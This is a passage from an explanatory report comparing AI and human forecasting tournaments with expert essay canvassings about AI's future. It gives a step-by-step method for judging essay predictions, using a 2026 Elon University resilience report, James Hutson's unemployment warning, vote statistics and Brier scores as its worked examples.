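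| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual results differed more. Professionals took the top four places, ahead of every bot, and people held six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

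Wilson's headline is that people beat bots, and the institute's is that AI has reached parity, but both comparisons found differences small enough to be due to chance. The designs explain much of the remaining disagreement. The superforecasters in ForecastBench last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots, but its spring comparison used only 99 questions, so the results are consistent with a range of true differences.

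#### Objections to the AI results

ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price on market questions, so a system can score well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the 527 entrants with enough settled market questions and found that 442 had done worse than the price. No entrant, human or AI, had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, after allowing for the number tested. The superforecaster median and Cassi's system came closest.

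Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a reason to defend them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it rightly notes that many questions favour a machine that can read a lot of data quickly, and that when many systems enter every two weeks, one may beat the human score by chance. Its emphasis in spring 2026 on the superforecasters' lead on market questions has held up less well, since Cassi's system had overtaken them by July.

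Evidence from open competition points towards parity between AI and human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

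Nearly all these questions closed within months, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI system could predict 2035 better than a person could. AI forecasters shared the superforecasters' low estimate for the Millennium problem.

### Setting tournaments beside essays

Nobody appears to have published a study that collected essays and structured forecasts on the same questions at the same time and scored both against what happened. The better scores in tournaments could therefore be due to easier questions, shorter horizons, better forecasters or a better method.

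| | Pew and Elon canvassings | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Usual horizon | About ten years | Weeks to about a year, with a few longer questions |
| Question | Broad, often with several claims and undefined words | One outcome, a date and a source |
| Answer | A vote or an essay, given once | A probability that people can revise |
| Reward | A chance to be quoted | A score and a ranking, sometimes money |
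| Who chooses the topics | Organisers, though respondents can add their own | Organisers |

The simple rules "no change" and "the trend continues" beat the majority in the canvassings, and Tetlock's experts and the individuals in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat them, so the problem is not limited to people who write essays. Combining answers did improve tournament forecasts, because a median of probabilities, unlike a vote share, keeps some information about how sure people are.

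A fixed question can also draw more information from the same expert. Someone who expected 78% of Americans to have fast home connections could only disagree with the 2004 broadband statement, just like someone who expected 30%. In a tournament, both would have estimated the share itself, and the first would have scored better because the actual figure was about 75%.

Scoring also changes forecasters' incentives. A canvassing respondent with a striking prediction is more likely to be quoted than one who expects little change, and faces no penalty if the prediction is wrong. In a tournament, an overconfident answer lowers the forecaster's score. Scoring probably discourages overconfidence less when the deadline is further away, as the extreme long-range forecasts in the 2022 tournament suggest.

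The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to combining a forecasting tournament with an essay canvassing, because the same people give both numbers and reasons. Its organisers can eventually check whether the most accurate forecasters also gave the best reasons. Karvetski, Tetlock and colleagues studied explanations from earlier tournaments and found that more accurate forecasters tended to compare a question with past cases and weigh opposing considerations.

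#### What tournaments leave out

A tournament produces forecasts only on the questions it asks. It would have had no place for the canvassing respondent's written comment that the internet would change emotions more than intelligence. Good Judgment similarly criticizes ForecastBench for not testing the work of choosing the right questions.

Question writers also favour what they can measure. They can settle whether a model reached a given score on the MATH benchmark, but a question about whether AI has improved schooling is much harder to write. The subjects that matter most to readers of canvassings, such as trust, family life and the quality of work, are often the hardest to fit into a tournament.

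Very small probabilities are another weak point. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the difference at a factor of a million. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback comes slowly and good short-run indicators are hard to find.

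Essays often make conditional claims, such as that AI will widen inequality unless governments tax its profits. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, and don't cover what would happen under a different policy. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Rising inequality might make a country more likely to tax AI profits, for example, so a forecaster could correctly predict high inequality in a country with the tax without believing that the tax made inequality worse. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

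## How to weigh an essay prediction about AI

Forecasting tournaments cover few of the things that essay writers predict, so a reader often has only an essay and a vote to go on. Pew and Elon University, and later Elon alone, have published five expert canvassings about AI since the start of 2023. Nobody can grade them yet, because their predictions are about 2035 or later.

*The Future of Human Agency*, which Elon University and Pew Research Center published in February 2023, is about how much control people will have over decisions by 2035. Respondents to Pew's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital* (2023) expected great benefits in health care and science by 2035 but had deep concerns about people's well-being. That autumn, more than 300 people wrote about the years to 2040, and many expected that societies would have to restructure or replace their institutions,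 according to Elon University. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), 301 people judged how AI would change 12 human abilities and traits. The newest report, by Anderson and Rainie (2026), is about resilience.

That report has long essays, such as one by James Hutson, who leads research on human-centred AI at Lindenwood University in Missouri, as well as a vote on how soon AI will play a larger role. The steps below work for both the essays and the vote.

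| Step | Common mistake | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Check who received the questions and who answered | Treating volunteers as a whole profession | "Experts say", with no count of invitations |
| Separate predictions from hopes, warnings, arguments and advice | Scoring a proposal as a forecast | "Should" in the essay, "will" in the summary |
| Mark the claims that have a date and a measure | Choosing the threshold after seeing the outcome | Undefined words such as "profound" or "widespread" |
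| Sort claims into capability, adoption and social effect | Jumping from what AI can do to what society will do | "AI is capable of", then a number of lost jobs |
| Read the vote as a count of opinions | Reading it as a probability, or treating shared views as independent evidence | "An 82% chance"; several essays that cite the same executive |
| Look up the trend and any structured forecast | Using a forecast of something slightly different | The same subject, but another date, country or unit |
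| Treat dissent as a list of possibilities | Quoting the most vivid respondent | One person's phrase in a headline about hundreds |
| Write down a probability and a date to check it | Stopping at "plausible" | No result would count as wrong |

### Who answered

The resilience canvassing had 386 participants, and about 330 to 360 of them answered each multiple-choice question, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026). The organisers invited more than 4,000 people, about half of whom they knew from earlier studies. Elon University had added 2,000 names to the list in the second half of 2025. The invitations went to AI executives and critics, psychologists, ethicists and scholars of resilience, among others, and anyone could pass the link on. People with strong feelings about a subject are usually more likely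 to volunteer, and inviting specialists in resilience probably adds to that skew.

Elon also polls the American public on the same subjects. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's list of reports, it asked adults in July 2025 about the 12 traits covered in *Being Human in 2035*. A news story about "an Elon survey" could therefore be about either the experts or the public.

### Predictions, advice and hopes

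The resilience report contains so much advice because the organisers asked for it. The essay prompt included the question "What actions must we take right now", and Rainie said in Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026), "We began to ask about solutions".

A summary can present an essayist's advice as a prediction. Anderson and Rainie's list of "predictive statements" includes "The retirement age will be manipulated" to keep employment high, which they credit to Nigel Cameron, a writer on technology policy. In the original essay, in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, Cameron spends most of the passage proposing that governments stop raising retirement ages and lower them as machines take over jobs. Cameron's actual forecast is more modest, a "non-trivial chance" that full employment will collapse.

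Other essays in the chapter contain hopes and plans. John Laudun, who studies online discourse at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, expects that in more than ten years' time governments will protect people better, and calls this "my hope". Jonathan Kolber, an advocate of basic income, expects proof before 2030 that his scheme works. His foundation intends to run the pilot, so he is partly announcing his own plans.

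Hutson's essay mixes several kinds of statement:

- The public currently splits into three groups of about 30% each, who are adapting to AI, unsure about it or refusing to adapt. This is a claim about the present, and a reader can ask for the studies behind it now. (The groups add up to 90%.)
- Schools should teach curiosity and adaptability instead of narrow specialisms. This is advice.
- Society risks a "sharp social and economic dislocation within the next five years, approaching 2030". This is a prediction, though he calls it a risk.
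- Without government help on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, "widespread unemployment and economic contraction are likely outcomes". This is a warning with a condition attached.

The heading above Hutson's essay is stronger than the last of these statements. It quotes him as writing that without intervention "there will be widespread unemployment", but those words do not appear in the essay as printed. He wrote "likely", not "will", so a reader who scored him from the heading alone would judge him on a certainty he did not express.

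### Dates and measures

The vote question asked when AI would come to play "a significantly larger role" in daily life and key systems, and 82% chose the next ten years or less. Since the canvassing closed on 12 February 2026, the deadline is 12 February 2036. The organisers did not define "significantly larger", so a reader has to supply a definition.

One possible measure is the share of American working hours in which people use AI. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about this share, and the median expert expected it to be 18% by 2030. A fair test of the vote is whether the share at least doubles between early 2026 and the deadline.

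Hutson's prediction of "widespread unemployment" needs a numerical threshold before it can be checked. An unemployment rate of 10% fits "widespread" better than the rate of at least 6% that another essayist, Jonathan Taplin of the University of Southern California, suggests an AI jobs crisis could bring to the United States. The American rate passed 6% in 2003, and few people called that mass unemployment. People who give up looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so a sharp fall in the participation rate, the share of adults who work or seek work, should also satisfy the prediction. That rate was 62.6% in 2025, and a fall below 60% within five years would be large. Hutson's two dates don't quite match, because five years from the canvassing ends in early 2031. The end of 2030 is a reasonable compromise.

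Some claims can't be tested. Stephen Downes, the Canadian researcher whose earlier forecast of institutional change ran late, now expects AI and robots to eliminate most white-collar and blue-collar work. If society still needs leaders and teachers, he writes, "this will be a sign that the AI revolution has ultimately failed". He could therefore explain the survival of those professions as a failure of the revolution rather than an error in his forecast. Dates can also be arbitrary. Charlie Kaufman, a security engineer, expects the greatest change in 10 to 20 years and adds that "it's the timeframe I find most interesting".

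### Capability, adoption and social effect

In the 2014 canvassing, respondents who expected large changes were most accurate about what AI would be able to do, less accurate about how widely people would use it, and least accurate about its effects on society. Hutson's claim about unemployment concerns social effects, the category with the worst record. His warning about "synthetic identity fraud" concerns a capability, but criminals were already using AI for fraud when he wrote, so a reader learns little about the future from it. The vote is mostly about adoption, though "key systems" could also include social effects.

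Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, distinguishes AI's capability to disrupt jobs from its effect on the economy. He writes that the capability to disrupt jobs on a massive scale could exist by the end of 2026, but adds, "It'll take some time to ripple through the economy". He is therefore not predicting mass job losses in 2026.

An economic study supports judging predictions about AI's progress separately from predictions about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how fast AI would progress by 2030 and what would happen to the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.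 So even a reader who was sure that AI would advance rapidly would still have to do most of the work of judging Hutson's claim.

The earlier record is a reason to start with low confidence in an essay prediction about AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will be wrong, because the AI of late 2026 can do far more than the AI of 2014 or even 2024.

### Votes and agreement

The 82% is about 270 to 295 people. If everyone who chose the next ten years gave that period more than an even chance, and everyone else gave it less than an even chance, then by Manski's bounds the group's average probability could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. But people had several periods to choose from, so some may have picked the first while giving it less than an even chance, and the true average could be below 41%.

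The table of votes is a safer source than the summary. Anderson and Rainie's summary reports that 13% thought the change was 20 to 30 years away, but those people chose the option of 10 to 20 years. The summary also gives 33% as the share who expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction with AI, and 31% as the share who expected the reverse. In the table the figures are 31% and 32%, so the order is reversed. The organisers also asked how many people would master each of eight dimensions of resilience, but left those votes out because the essays did not address the dimensions. Structured panels have similar problems. Good Judgment complained that a blog post about one of LEAP's surveys left out qualifications in the full report.

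Agreement among respondents is weaker evidence than their number suggests. People who read the same news and attend the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, then the average of n opinions is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 280 people are equivalent to about five independent forecasters. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among Elon's respondents, but even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large group.

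A reader who sees the same figure in several essays about jobs may be counting one or two executives' opinions many times. Shumer cites a prediction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, gives Amodei's prediction as half of all white-collar jobs. Taplin relies on Elon Musk and on the head of Ford, who also gave the figure of half of white-collar workers. Shumer's contribution was itself a long excerpt from an essay he had posted on 9 February, three days before the canvassing closed.

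### Trends and structured forecasts

In mid-2026, Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, reported that its panel expected American unemployment of about 4.4% from the end of 2026 to mid-2027. The most pessimistic quarter of the panel expected nearly 4.7%, still well below 10%. SIEPR judges that AI has probably had a small effect on total employment so far, though it may partly explain why new graduates are having difficulty finding work.

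Karger and colleagues have the closest structured forecast for the period to 2030. The median respondent in every group expected the labour force participation rate to decline slightly, in line with an ageing population. Under rapid progress, economists' estimates for 2030 ran from 54.7% to 62.3% between the 10th and 90th percentiles, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. A large fall is therefore possible, but it is towards the low end of the estimates for a scenario that may not happen. HRD's headline omits that the ten million lost jobs are a forecast for 2050 under rapid progress.

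Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll in which economists were also rather unsure how AI will affect jobs. It also quotes the description of an old television programme about microchips, which foresaw the loss of millions of jobs and could have run in 2026 with few changes. People have often wrongly predicted mass technological unemployment, and that record is a useful baseline for judging predictions about AI.

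Hutson's remark that employers are restructuring or eliminating entry-level work has better support. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was 7%, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panel members blamed AI and others the wider economy.

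A forecast used to weigh an essay prediction has to be about the same thing. Murphy and colleagues' median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. An Elon poll in May 2026 found that 27% of adult internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. This doesn't establish that the forecast came true four years early, because "significant" interactions need not be daily and the poll covered only internet users.

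When two panels answer similar questions that have no measurable outcome, only the direction of their answers is worth comparing. In *Being Human in 2035*, 40% of respondents expected AI to improve decision-making and problem-solving, and 30% expected it to harm them. For social and emotional intelligence, 14% expected improvement and 50% expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same directions in spring 2026, when 73% of its experts expected Americans to become better at solving problems over 20 years and 68% expected them to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

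### Dissenting and vivid answers

Government Technology's *Elon University Research Warns Greatest AI Risk Is 'Superstupidity'* takes its headline from one essayist, the futurist Roger Spitz. Respondents did not vote on superstupidity. Press coverage of *Being Human in 2035* had similar problems. The Imagining the Digital Future Center lists a CNN story that put "The 'Father of the Internet'" ahead of the hundreds of other respondents, and an eWeek story with the headline "Experts Paint a Mostly Bleak Picture". Negative votes outnumbered positive ones on nine of the 12 traits, but on the overall question, 50% expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better.

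The unusual answers are more useful as a list of things that could happen. Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute in London, thinks AI's likely impact is that "people stop existing". Downes thinks that preserving skills and self-worth "won't be a problem". Laudun argues that AI can't deliver much of what industries are planning on, and suspects that its finances depend on a few companies paying one another. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communications scholar in Israel, expects most of the adjustment to happen between 2036 and 2046. Only 4% of voters foresaw modest change or none, so the vote alone wouldn't show most of this variety.

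The list suggests two ways Hutson's claim could be wrong. A financial collapse in the AI industry could raise unemployment without AI replacing anyone, or the dislocation he expects could come after 2030 because adjustment is slow.

### Numbers and reasons

In December 2026, reasonable probabilities for the vote and for Hutson's essay would be these:

| Claim | Check on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
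| People use AI in at least twice as large a share of American working hours as in early 2026 | 12 February 2036 | 95% |
| People use AI in most American working hours | 12 February 2036 | 25% |
| At the 15 top technology companies, no more than 10% of new hires have a year's experience or less | 31 December 2030 | 75% |
| American unemployment reaches 10%, or the participation rate falls below 60%, in any month | 31 December 2030 | 15% |
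| The same happens, and most economists name AI as the main cause | 31 December 2030 | 5% |

A doubling only requires the current trend to continue, and probably only a financial collapse or very strict regulation would prevent it. The 95% is higher than the 82% who voted for ten years or less, but the two figures measure different things.

Use in most working hours is a much stronger claim. Even if the panel's 18% for 2030 proves right, the share of hours would have to nearly triple afterward, and many people work with their hands. The estimate is still as high as 25% because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the canvassing, 56% expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions. That is a looser claim, because recommendation software might already count as "influence".

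The 75% for entry-level hiring is based on the panel's forecast and allows for a recovery like the one that brought the share back to 15% in 2023.

American unemployment has reached 10% in three separate periods since monthly records began in 1948 (1982–83, 2009 and 2020). That is about once every 26 years, or a chance of roughly 15% in any four years. The low current rate is a reason to go below 15%, while the rapid progress of AI and the extra test on participation are reasons to go above it. These adjustments roughly cancel, so the estimate stays at 15%. None of the three earlier peaks was due to automation, so most of the 15% comes from ordinary recessions and shocks, which leaves 5% for automation.

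These numbers leave out Hutson's condition about government help, because including it would be misleading. Suppose that unemployment or participation crosses its threshold in 15 of 100 possible futures, and that the government responds with a huge programme in ten of those and in none of the others. Of the 90 futures without a programme, only five, about 6%, have the crisis. The share would be that low because governments tend to act once a crisis has begun, as the American government did in 2009 and 2020, so it would not prove Hutson wrong about what happens without help.

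Writing the numbers down lets a reader compare the forecasts later. If the crisis doesn't happen, a 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02, and if it does, 0.72. If Hutson's "likely" means 70% and the condition is ignored, his scores in the same two cases would be 0.49 and 0.09. A reader can also revise the estimate before 2030. Unemployment clearly above 4.7% in mid-2027 would be worse than the pessimistic quarter of Indeed's panel expected and would be a good reason to raise the 15%.

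### When to read essays and when to look for a forecast

Essay writers can raise issues that the organisers had not thought to ask about. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) quotes an organiser who was surprised that questions about individual resilience drew so many answers about institutions. A vote on options written by the organisers would not have revealed this.

Essays also give reasons, which readers can turn into measurable questions. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues that AI can hurt workers without replacing them, because employers can weaken their bargaining power by threatening to manage with fewer people. This effect would show up in wages but not in a forecast of unemployment. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found wages had not fallen in the American sectors most exposed to AI, although employment there had lagged, so the evidence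 doesn't yet support Santens's argument.

The case against relying on essay predictions is that many are too vague to be proved wrong, and writers face no penalty when a confident one fails. Shumer writes "I'm not exaggerating" and Hutson writes "likely," but both risk equally little by being wrong, and readers have no record of either man's earlier forecasts to help them decide whom to trust more.

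| What a reader wants | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Consequences that nobody is measuring yet | Essays, including the dissenting ones |
| Reasons for expecting a change | Essays, or the written reasons of a forecasting panel |
| Whether a defined event will happen within about a year | A forecasting tournament |
| A quantity several years ahead | The trend, then a panel that gives a range |
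| How people use AI or feel about it now | A poll of the public |

If nobody has forecast the quantity, a reader can now get a forecast from an AI system. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. This agreement does not prove the estimates are accurate, particularly if they rest on the same published evidence. Such systems also have little record on long-range questions about a whole society, which are the subject of most AI essays.

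The systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which Alexander's allies were working for, at 1% and 2.2%. He thought the question was not the kind the systems were good at, and he did not give up on the treaty. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. Readers who write down their own probability before consulting a forecast can at least see whether they are rejecting it because it challenges theirs.
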